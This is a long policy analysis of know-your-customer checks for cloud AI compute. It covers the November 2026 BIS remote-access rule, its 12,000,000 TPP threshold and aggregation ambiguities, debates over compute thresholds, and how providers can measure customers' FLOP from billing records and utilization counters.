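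Trade groups also feared that customers would leave for foreign providers. CCIA (2024), which represents technology companies, raised the effect on global competitiveness, as did the think tank ITIF in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). BIS's main safeguard would require the Secretary to consider the harm to US providers when banning accounts from particular countries or people, but it would not cover business lost through the everyday checks. That loss would probably be greatest among small customers, because they can rent an ordinary server almost anywhere, while someone who needs thousands of the newest accelerators has far fewer options.

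The training reports also posed a practical problem for providers. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several industry groups signed, pointed out that providers do not readily have information on customers' training or cybersecurity practices, and suggested limiting the reports to countries of concern. The problem seems manageable for the biggest customers, because a provider could ask for those details when negotiating a large contract. It would be harder to get them from a customer that built up its use gradually through standard online orders.

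Some of the industry would have accepted checks on a narrower group. BSA, a software trade association, said customer checks could be useful if the government aimed them at the most capable models, and it wanted separate rules for the two executive orders. Microsoft also asked for targeted checks and less data collection, as Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

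### How much a light check at signup could cover

A tiered scheme could adopt much of the universal approach. Egan and Heim were open to light identity checks for all cloud customers. A provider could verify each customer's name, country and payment method at signup and ask companies to declare their owners. It would verify those owners and ask about purpose only when the customer approached the boundary. If the twenty companies in the earlier example declared their common owner honestly, the provider could treat them as one customer and start the closer checks in time.

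An owner willing to lie could name twenty different people, and a provider that accepted small customers' declarations without checking them would not notice. Verifying the owners of every company would make this harder, but it would bring back much of the burden that tiering is supposed to avoid.

One compromise would be to verify owners when a company first asks for accelerators. New AWS customers already have to request access to several types of accelerator machine. People renting an ordinary server to host a website would never face the ownership check, but hackers using the same kind of server wouldn't either, so this compromise would do little for the original purpose of Executive Order 13984. That is a good reason to write separate rules for hacking and for large-scale AI training, as BSA advises.

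Either rule would have to reach resellers' customers as well, since verifying a distributor does not identify the companies behind it.

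## The case for starting from the customer's country and owners

A compute boundary applies equally to a company in Beijing and one in Boston. People who worry mainly about which governments gain from advanced AI would have the provider first check where a customer is headquartered and which company is its ultimate parent, the one at the top of its chain of ownership. Those two facts would determine whether any restrictions applied, and compute volume would be used only to exempt small users.

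A test based on the customer's country and owners needs less upkeep than a compute threshold, which has to be revised as better algorithms change what a given number of FLOP can achieve. Large customers from friendly countries would also face fewer questions. A Norwegian university could rent 5,000 H100s without explaining its research, once the provider had confirmed its identity.

The other main argument is consistency. US rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country, but the same company could rent identical chips there without one. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was set to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s (a figure from Tom's Hardware) in Malaysia through a cloud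 partner. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, and the article found no sign that ByteDance was breaking the rules.

Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that a few rented chips would add little to what China already had. A deal for 36,000 of Nvidia's newer chips weakens that argument. Their warning that a ban would speed up China's chip industry still applies, and may be stronger, because banning deals this large would send more business to Chinese chipmakers.

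### Why renting fell outside the export rules

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed that position in 2014. That left a gap, because a Malaysian data centre could sell time on its chips to a company that would have needed a licence to buy them.

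Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. He argues that the US government had mostly chosen this system, for good reasons. Officials had begun to tighten it by January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for exporting certain chips to China. One condition required the recipient to screen its customers rigorously, to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

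The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to serve certain customers. It does not declare cloud access itself an export, so chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside the control, whoever rents them. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position considerably but does not fully overturn it.

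### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. The section applies to data centres that provide a "significant" volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS decides each licence application case by case, so crossing the threshold does not automatically rule out a deal.

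The licence requirement can also arise long after the original sale. Suppose a Thai data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai banks, then loses the banks and rents the chips to a Chinese AI company. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, now needs a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this holds even if the company that now has the chips had no part in the original purchase. The requirement also applies if a foreign manufacturer built the chips into its own servers. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American content, but this control does not.

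BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because in its view they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption makes the data centre's job harder, because an operator relying on it has to know what the customer is running as well as who the customer is. ByteDance, for instance, could use the same kind of chip to rank videos and to train a language model.

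Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions".

The rule also exempts some companies based on where they are headquartered. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. If a Malaysian firm and an American firm ordered the same servers for neighbouring buildings in Johor, only the Malaysian firm's supplier would need this licence.

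### Finding the headquarters and the parent

The ultimate-parent test stops a Chinese company from avoiding the control by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It also fills a gap in the 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers, which relied on identifying individual owners and could miss a foreign company with thousands of small shareholders. Under the new rule, the parent company's location is enough to trigger the control.

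Individual owners are harder to deal with. A Singapore company wholly owned by one person in Shanghai has no Chinese parent company, so the licence requirement, read literally, might not apply. But the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" and look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. That should reveal the owner in Shanghai, and the operator would then have to judge whether the company's real headquarters was in Singapore.

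Public descriptions of even a well-known company can conflict. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) calls Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, a Singapore company, while *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) calls it Chinese. If Megaspeed rented chips in a foreign data centre, whether the supplier needed a licence could depend on which description applied.

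The November rule relies much more on where a customer is headquartered and who its parent company is than banks' customer checks do. A criminal group operating through a company in a country outside D:5 could rent far more than 12,000,000 TPP without triggering this control.

### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so at most 758 of them fit under the limit. Fewer of the newer chips fit. ByteDance's Malaysian deal involved 500 racks of 72 chips each, and only four of those racks would stay below the limit.

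Running continuously at 40% utilization, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and about 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. They would pass 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in just under 13 months. Reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years. The limit therefore keeps a covered customer at a single site far below the scale of the largest training runs, but it does not cap the customer's total computation.

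Like any capacity limit, this one does not depend on how long a rental lasts. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed the limit. If it rented 750 for a year, it would stay below the limit but do about 274 times as much computation.

The table applies the rule to invented customers of a data centre outside the United States. It assumes that the supplier knows who they are and that the data centre has no other covered customers.

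| Customer | H100s | Licence needed under the remote-access control? |
|---|---|---|
| French company with a French parent, training a model | 50,000 | No |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, training a model | 700 | No |
| The same subsidiary after expanding | 800 | Yes |
| Chinese online shop, recommending products | 5,000 | No |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies, each training a model | 500 each | Only if the limit applies to their combined use |

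### One customer's use, or everyone's

The last row of the table shows a serious ambiguity in the rule, which does not make clear whether all covered customers share a single allowance of 12,000,000 TPP or each has its own. The rule's opening summary describes the control as covering compute supplied to "companies" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests a shared allowance. The background section describes the licence requirement as covering compute supplied to "an entity", which suggests separate allowances, but it uses "companies" again for later changes of use and existing services.

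Lawyers' summaries don't settle it either. Wiley's alert uses "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes "companies" and describes the limit as applying to access at a single data centre or across linked ones. Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest. Its wording and advice fit a combined limit somewhat better, without proving it. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator would count all its covered customers together toward the limit.

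Suppose 95 small Chinese companies each rent one machine with eight H100s from the same data centre. Together they have 760 chips, so the data centre would exceed a combined limit even though no customer has used more than about 1% of the allowance. The exemption for small use would then protect small data centres rather than small customers. A large operator would need to know the headquarters and parent of everyone renting even one machine, which is close to the universal identity checks that many cloud companies opposed in 2024.

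If each customer has its own limit, the operator can worry less about small accounts, but customers can more easily get around the limit by splitting their rentals. A Chinese group could have two subsidiaries rent 700 H100s each, and whether the rule counted them as one customer would depend on how BIS interpreted "entity". A combined limit avoids that problem within a data centre, since both subsidiaries have the same Chinese parent and their chips would count towards the same total.

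### The objection to linked data centres

The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But large cloud companies run many of their sites this way for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a service running when one building loses power. A provider with ten linked sites, each renting 80 H100s to Chinese companies, could exceed a combined limit with 800 chips. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and the aggregation method in particular.

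But counting linked sites together stops an operator from splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings, connecting them with fast cables and claiming two allowances. A narrower definition might cover only sites with connections fast enough to work on the same training run. That would spare providers that only copy data between sites, but it would also let a customer run inference across many sites without their combined compute being counted. The rule's stated aim covers running advanced models as well as training them, so BIS has a reason to resist the narrower definition.

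A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, for a total of 2,100, while staying below the limit at each one. Slow connections between the sites would make it difficult to train one model across all three, but the company could easily use the chips for separate experiments or to answer users' questions.

The industry had little chance to raise any of this beforehand because, Johnson reports, the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 export-control law to issue the rule without first asking for comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, less than a month before existing services need their licences, so an operator may have to apply before it knows how BIS will respond to the complaints about aggregation.

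### The objection on older deployments

Many operators bought their chips and signed their Chinese customers while BIS's stated position was the one in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. They can also cite guidance from 31 May 2026, in which BIS (2026) told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using advanced chips if their activities otherwise complied with the export rules. The assurance also covered storing, servicing and disposing of the chips (*BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*). Less than six months later, the same operators learned that some of their services would need a licence.

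BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing one, arguing that exporters already needed a licence for chips that were "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country, wherever the chips went. Much of the dispute is probably about what "for" means. If a data centre ordered 10,000 chips to fulfil a contract with a single Chinese company, BIS could argue that the chips had been for that company all along. The operator could reply that it owned the chips and sold only computing time, which BIS had said was outside the rules. Morrison Foerster call the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments "significant but contestable".

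Operators who bought chips for general use and later took on a Chinese customer have a stronger argument than those who built a site around one. The May guidance may not help the second group, because it protected only operators who were otherwise following the rules. The 90-day period makes the change easier for both groups, and the stated consequence of missing the deadline affects future exports. Even so, losing access to new chips could ruin a data centre company, and 90 days is very short for an operator with a customer on a five-year contract.

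### The first weeks

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's report that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written itself.

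Suppliers seem to have reacted within days. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Lenders have reportedly paused financing for related projects, and some data centre operators that rent to Chinese companies are said to be trying to sell their chips.

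Two dollar figures have appeared alongside these reports, both from SemiAnalysis. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) says the firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm's own article gives at least $11 billion for 2026, from public trade statistics. That number seems to measure trade in servers rather than lost business, so it does not corroborate the $12.58 billion.

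These effects so far provide little evidence of how well checks on customers' headquarters work. The separate licence requirement for the five countries could fully explain the halt in shipments, since it applies whether or not a data centre has Chinese customers. The sale of chips by operators with Chinese tenants is more informative, because it suggests that some would rather leave the business than apply for a licence. But the evidence is second-hand and covers barely two weeks.

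The effect on Chinese developers will also depend on where else they can get computing power. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and keep running their finished models abroad. Inference is easier than training to spread across small, unlinked sites, so it would also be easier to keep below the limit.

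### The bill in Congress

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access to controlled technology directly under export-control law. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation on 4 December.

The November rule makes the bill less urgent but not redundant. Under the rule, BIS can regulate a rental only through the export or transfer of the chips involved. A law covering remote access itself would give BIS a firmer legal basis if operators challenged the rule by citing the agency's old opinions. It could also let the government restrict access to chips in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

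## The case against compute volume as a test

Even the November 2026 rule, which starts from the customer's headquarters, uses compute volume to exempt small users. Critics doubt that volume can separate risky customers from harmless ones. Hooker (2024), a machine-learning researcher, argued early on in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker added that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number.

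Part of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), not by compute. The essay lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But a small model trained on more data can use as much compute as a large one. Later studies measure compute itself. Some arguments based on them support only a lower or moving boundary, while others would rule out a boundary at any level.

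### Arguments for a lower or moving boundary

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a threshold fixed in FLOP covers less of the danger each year. Estimates of the rate differ a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in 231 language models. The study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, covers all stages of training. In it, Anson Ho guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

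*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measured how quickly later models matched a level that an earlier model had already reached, and found a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. This rate is the most relevant to a tier boundary, because the worry is that an unchecked customer will repeat what a leading developer did a year or two earlier. It is also the least certain, because the method fits lines through a handful of models. Ho notes that the same approach has sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

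The table takes a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today and calculates what it would need in two years, assuming 40% utilization.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in two years | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | about 8,100 | $52 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | about 3,600 | $23 million |
| 10-fold | 10^24 FLOP | about 325 | $2.1 million |
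| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | about 13 | $83,000 |

A compute boundary can become outdated well within two years. If training efficiency triples each year, then in less than eight months a customer could reproduce a 10^26-FLOP model without reaching Egan and Heim's 50% warning level. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, this would be possible in less than four months.

The best reply is that customers with little compute may benefit less from these gains than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as compute grows. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. But the experiments went no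 higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the results for 10^23 are extrapolations. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain much of the progress.

Recent models give the reply little support. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Some of the companies that develop these open-weight models have far less compute than the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

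The lag may be longer for dangerous abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't test dangerous cyber skills, so the release doesn't refute Amodei's estimate.

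The ageing argument does not defeat volume tests in general, because a regulator can lower the boundary. But lowering it makes the tests more burdensome. Even for fixed boundaries, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. Lowering the boundary each year would add to those numbers.

Hooker proposed setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, alongside an index of several measures of risk. A percentile would limit the number of models above the threshold. But the threshold would rise as developers used more compute, whereas the ageing argument implies that it should fall. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Hooker's index would therefore have to identify the capable models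 that fell below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler's preferred alternative, "effective compute", multiplies the compute used by the gain in efficiency. They consider it a highly promising measure for regulating developers, who could estimate their own efficiency. But a cloud provider can't estimate a customer's efficiency, because it doesn't know what algorithms or data the customer is using.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that thresholds give developers another reason to economize on compute. That effect is probably small. A customer that halves the compute for a 10^26-FLOP run saves more than $100 million at $2.95 an hour, which is a much stronger incentive than avoiding questions about its owners.

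Another objection is that the government already knows the largest users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Officials don't need a cloud provider to identify a company that large. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 were fine for getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government, but would probably be ineffective for anything more demanding.

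Closer checks are more useful for a large customer whose ownership is unclear, such as Megaspeed, a chip buyer that may be Singaporean or Chinese. A compute threshold would catch such a company even if nobody had listed it by name. The objection also weakens as the threshold is lowered, because a 10^25-FLOP run costs about $21 million, which many companies unknown to officials could afford. The objection is therefore an argument against checking only the very largest customers.

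### Arguments against a boundary at any level

Customers can also gain capability without a large training run. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways: spending more compute on each answer, building tools and software around a model, and giving it access to restricted material such as classified data. In one test they cite, a new method of combining many attempts at an answer brought the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

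Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Executive Order 14110 cover only training compute, so a developer can stay below them and make up the difference later. In Ansari's example, which uses hypothetical figures, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass would take only 10^24 if it sampled many answers or reasoned for longer. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones or expand a model that someone has already trained.

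Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, also saves compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. Someone other than the customer or its cloud provider could have trained the larger model.

A cloud provider that tests customers by accelerator-hours would catch one that rented 5,000 chips only to run a model, which a regulator that looks only at training would miss. The test is weaker against a customer running a single copy of a model, which needs little compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files for the top open-weight models come to about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of two machines with eight H100s each.

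Those 16 chips would cost about $34,000 a month at $2.95 an hour. Running all year at 40% utilization, they would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the AI Act's threshold. They would also use only about 2% of the 12,000,000 TPP allowed under the remote-access rule. A boundary low enough to catch this customer would also catch many ordinary start-ups.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that gains from extra inference tend to level off, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to make good use of most of it. If a dangerous task needs a huge amount of inference, the customer will also need a large cluster, which a volume test can catch. Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still limits what clever software can achieve, and that the most striking demonstrations used models at or near the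 frontier. They reply that freely available models keep improving, so more people can reach dangerous results even if the best results still require the best models.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends training thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a good description when GPT-4 was the standard, but GPT-5 is at least one important exception, since OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was because the company concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. The same analysis predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute, so the exception doesn't prove that scale has stopped mattering.

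Some serious harms may need very little rented compute. Shortly before Executive Order 14110 was issued, the technology newsletter Interconnected argued that a customer's identity matters more than the amount of compute. Its example was a terrorist group running a tiny workload on AI chips, which an American regulator would still want to know about.

The clearest real cases come from computer hacking. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. This did not require a large cluster. Goemans and colleagues cite another Chinese state-backed group that built an elaborate system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Because Claude is available only as a service, the attackers did not need to rent accelerators to run it. A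 cloud provider that checked its own customers by volume would have identified Anthropic, a large and well-known company, but not the people using its model.

Biological models are harder to judge by compute. Hooker notes that they generally need far less of it than language models. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models by a factor of about six, but Hooker saw no clear sign that it was more dangerous than earlier models. A low threshold can therefore catch harmless work. The order applied this threshold only to models trained primarily on biological data, so developers could also avoid it by keeping such data just under half of the training set.

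Supporters of a high boundary would leave these smaller risks to other safeguards, which makes sense if the purpose is to watch for new abilities at the frontier. But a high boundary doesn't help a government whose main worry is hacking or a small biological model, and lowering it far enough to catch the dangerous customer would also bring in thousands of harmless ones.

### Arguments against any check by a cloud provider

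Customers can avoid cloud checks by buying their own hardware or going abroad. Ansari points out in an earlier study of hardware controls that a provider's billing records do not cover computers on the customer's premises. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that developers are getting better at training a model across several clusters or on volunteers' hardware, which makes a project harder to detect and shut down.

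Customers who need the most compute would still find it difficult to avoid the checks by buying their own hardware. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and Egan and Heim note that frontier models need so much compute that cloud companies have gained a central role. Someone who needs only 16 chips, however, can buy two servers. This option therefore undermines a low threshold most, but it undermines universal identity checks and a test of the customer's country just as much, so it is no reason to prefer either of those to volume.

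ITIF's privacy objections also apply to any check that relies on documents. Most countries lack a widely used electronic identity system, so providers would have to inspect documents in many languages, and customers would have to send scans that hackers could steal. Providers would also have to check American customers to find the foreign ones. These objections are weaker against a tiered scheme than a universal one, because only larger customers, most of them companies, would have to send documents.

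ITIF also considers the comparison with banking weak, because a bank sees what a transaction is, while a cloud provider generally can't see what its customer is doing. Crossing a compute threshold reveals little about whether the work is malicious, and ITIF objects that a reporting rule treats everyone who crosses it as a possible threat. This objection applies more strongly to automatic reports to the government than to a few extra questions from the provider. ITIF also called such thresholds arbitrary, because capabilities keep changing and a malicious customer could stay just below the threshold.

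ITIF says part of the threat to competitiveness comes from the reporting duty, because foreign customers do not want the US government to know how they use cloud services. European governments already cite the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold overseas, as a reason to favour local providers. France's security label for cloud services effectively shuts out foreign companies. A reporting rule would strengthen the argument for local providers even if it covered only a few dozen customers, since those customers would have the most valuable secrets. A provider could reduce the problem by keeping its records and releasing them only on a lawful request, as California's SB 1047 proposed.

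ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) raised the same concern about foreign trust before anyone had proposed a compute threshold for the scheme. That concern is about what the US government learns from cloud companies, so it applies whatever prompts the check. Interconnected's concern was domestic competition. Large cloud companies already have compliance departments because they serve banks, so new duties could give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

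Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach in *It's just distributed computing* (2025). He argues that "AI" is a name for many uses of a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, and that governing it would mean "total control of distributed computing". He thinks governments should regulate particular applications instead. In an earlier version of the argument, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is not even a useful name for what governments want to regulate.

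Checking the owners of a few dozen cloud customers falls far short of total control. Regulating applications would also do little to stop someone who builds a weapon in secret, since that person won't apply for a licence. But Mueller has a point about where closing loopholes could lead. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI development, discusses monitoring smaller clusters, asking internet companies to look for signs of distributed training, and restricting some AI research. He suggests regular interviews with researchers as one way to enforce those restrictions. A government would need more of these measures if a dangerous model took less compute to build.

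### Evidence on harm from small amounts of compute

Whether a volume test can work depends on how much compute a person needs to do serious harm, and there is little public evidence on that. Investigators could provide some by publishing how many accelerator-hours attackers rented in serious cases of AI misuse, and which models they used through someone else's service. If most attackers rented no accelerators, no tier boundary would have caught them. Past cases would still be weak evidence about dangers that only future models can create.

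Controlled experiments could fill part of that gap. Researchers could give teams of similar skill an open-weight model and compute budgets of, say, $34,000, $340,000 and $3.4 million, then test them on safe substitutes for dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. Each team could spend its budget on training, fine-tuning or inference. If teams with the smallest budget did almost as well as those with the largest, the case for any volume boundary would be very weak. If success rose sharply between $340,000 and $3.4 million, a boundary in that range would make sense. Repeating the experiment each year would show how fast the boundary needed to fall.

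The result would also have to be compared with ordinary customers' bills. Suppose a dangerous project needed 300 H100s for a month. A provider with ten customers using that much compute could look closely at all of them, but one with 5,000 would need something besides volume to identify the dangerous one. Goemans and colleagues doubt that the inference needed for misuse would be unusual enough for a provider to notice, and nobody has published the comparison that would test this.

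## Can a provider measure how much compute a customer uses?

A provider can count each customer's accelerator-hours almost exactly, but it has to estimate utilization to convert those hours into FLOP. It can also misjudge whether a workload is training or inference.

### What the records show

Providers already hold most of the relevant records, because they have to bill customers and keep the machines working. Heim and colleagues learned from interviews that large and small providers often track how heavily customers use the chips and how the machines communicate, to improve their services. A provider can collect everything in the table without reading a customer's code or data.

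| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type of chip, number of chips and hours rented | Whether the chips were busy |
| Cluster allocation logs | Which machines the customer had at each moment | What the customer ran on them |
| Network layout | Whether the machines could work together on one job | Whether they did |
| Network traffic | How the machines shared work, and whether machines elsewhere took part | The number of operations |
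| Power draw | Whether the chips were busy or idle | The number of operations and the number format |
| Utilization counters | The share of the chips' peak speed in use | The purpose of the work |

Customers can disguise their network traffic, power draw and utilization, usually by running their work less efficiently. Billing and allocation records are much harder to falsify. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today, but notes that they cover only one provider's machines.

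### From accelerator-hours to FLOP

To estimate a customer's total computation, the provider fills in the earlier formula:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days has rented 720,000 accelerator-hours. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so over those 2,592,000 seconds the customer could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The real total depends on utilization and on the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic doubles both the peak rate and the maximum total.

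| Utilization | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100% (peak) | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

A customer at 20% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would get the same invoice as one at 50% in 8-bit. The second customer would have done five times as many operations, and so would have reached the threshold in Executive Order 14110 five times as fast.

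A provider that can't measure utilization has to assume a figure, and no single figure is accurate for every customer. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on H100s. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller project that used about 250,000 hours on A100s. Its developers calculated a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP by multiplying the A100's peak speed by the utilization they observed at each stage, which was only about 8% in one stage. Their total implies an average utilization of roughly 20%. A provider assuming 40% would have estimated 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and wrongly placed the project above a 10^23 boundary.

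### Measuring utilization

A provider can measure utilization with counters on the chip instead of assuming it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Nvidia uses on its own clusters. The method calculates utilization as the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are active, multiplied by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the units are active in half the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilization is 40%. The customer doesn't have to change its software.

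In controlled tests, the method came within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros, and the counters include the work done on those zeros. Padding added 2–3% on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions and could add more than 50% for very small ones, but large training runs rarely use very small matrices.

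The match was looser on real work. Across 608 training jobs, the correlation between the counters and the figures reported by the training software was 0.78. Some of the disagreement came from software errors. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilization when the counters showed 26%, because it had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. A provider that asked customers for their own totals could therefore get a figure about double the true one from an honest customer.

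Pedersen and colleagues also found that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, below the healthy range of 35–50%. If cloud customers are similar, a standard assumption of 40% would make the compute estimate for a typical job about twice the actual figure.

The counters still don't show which number format the customer is using, and 40% of the 8-bit peak is twice as many operations as 40% of the 16-bit peak. Other counters can distinguish the formats, but Heim and colleagues say it would be unusual for a provider to track an individual customer in that much detail. They would want the provider's terms of service to explain the practice clearly.

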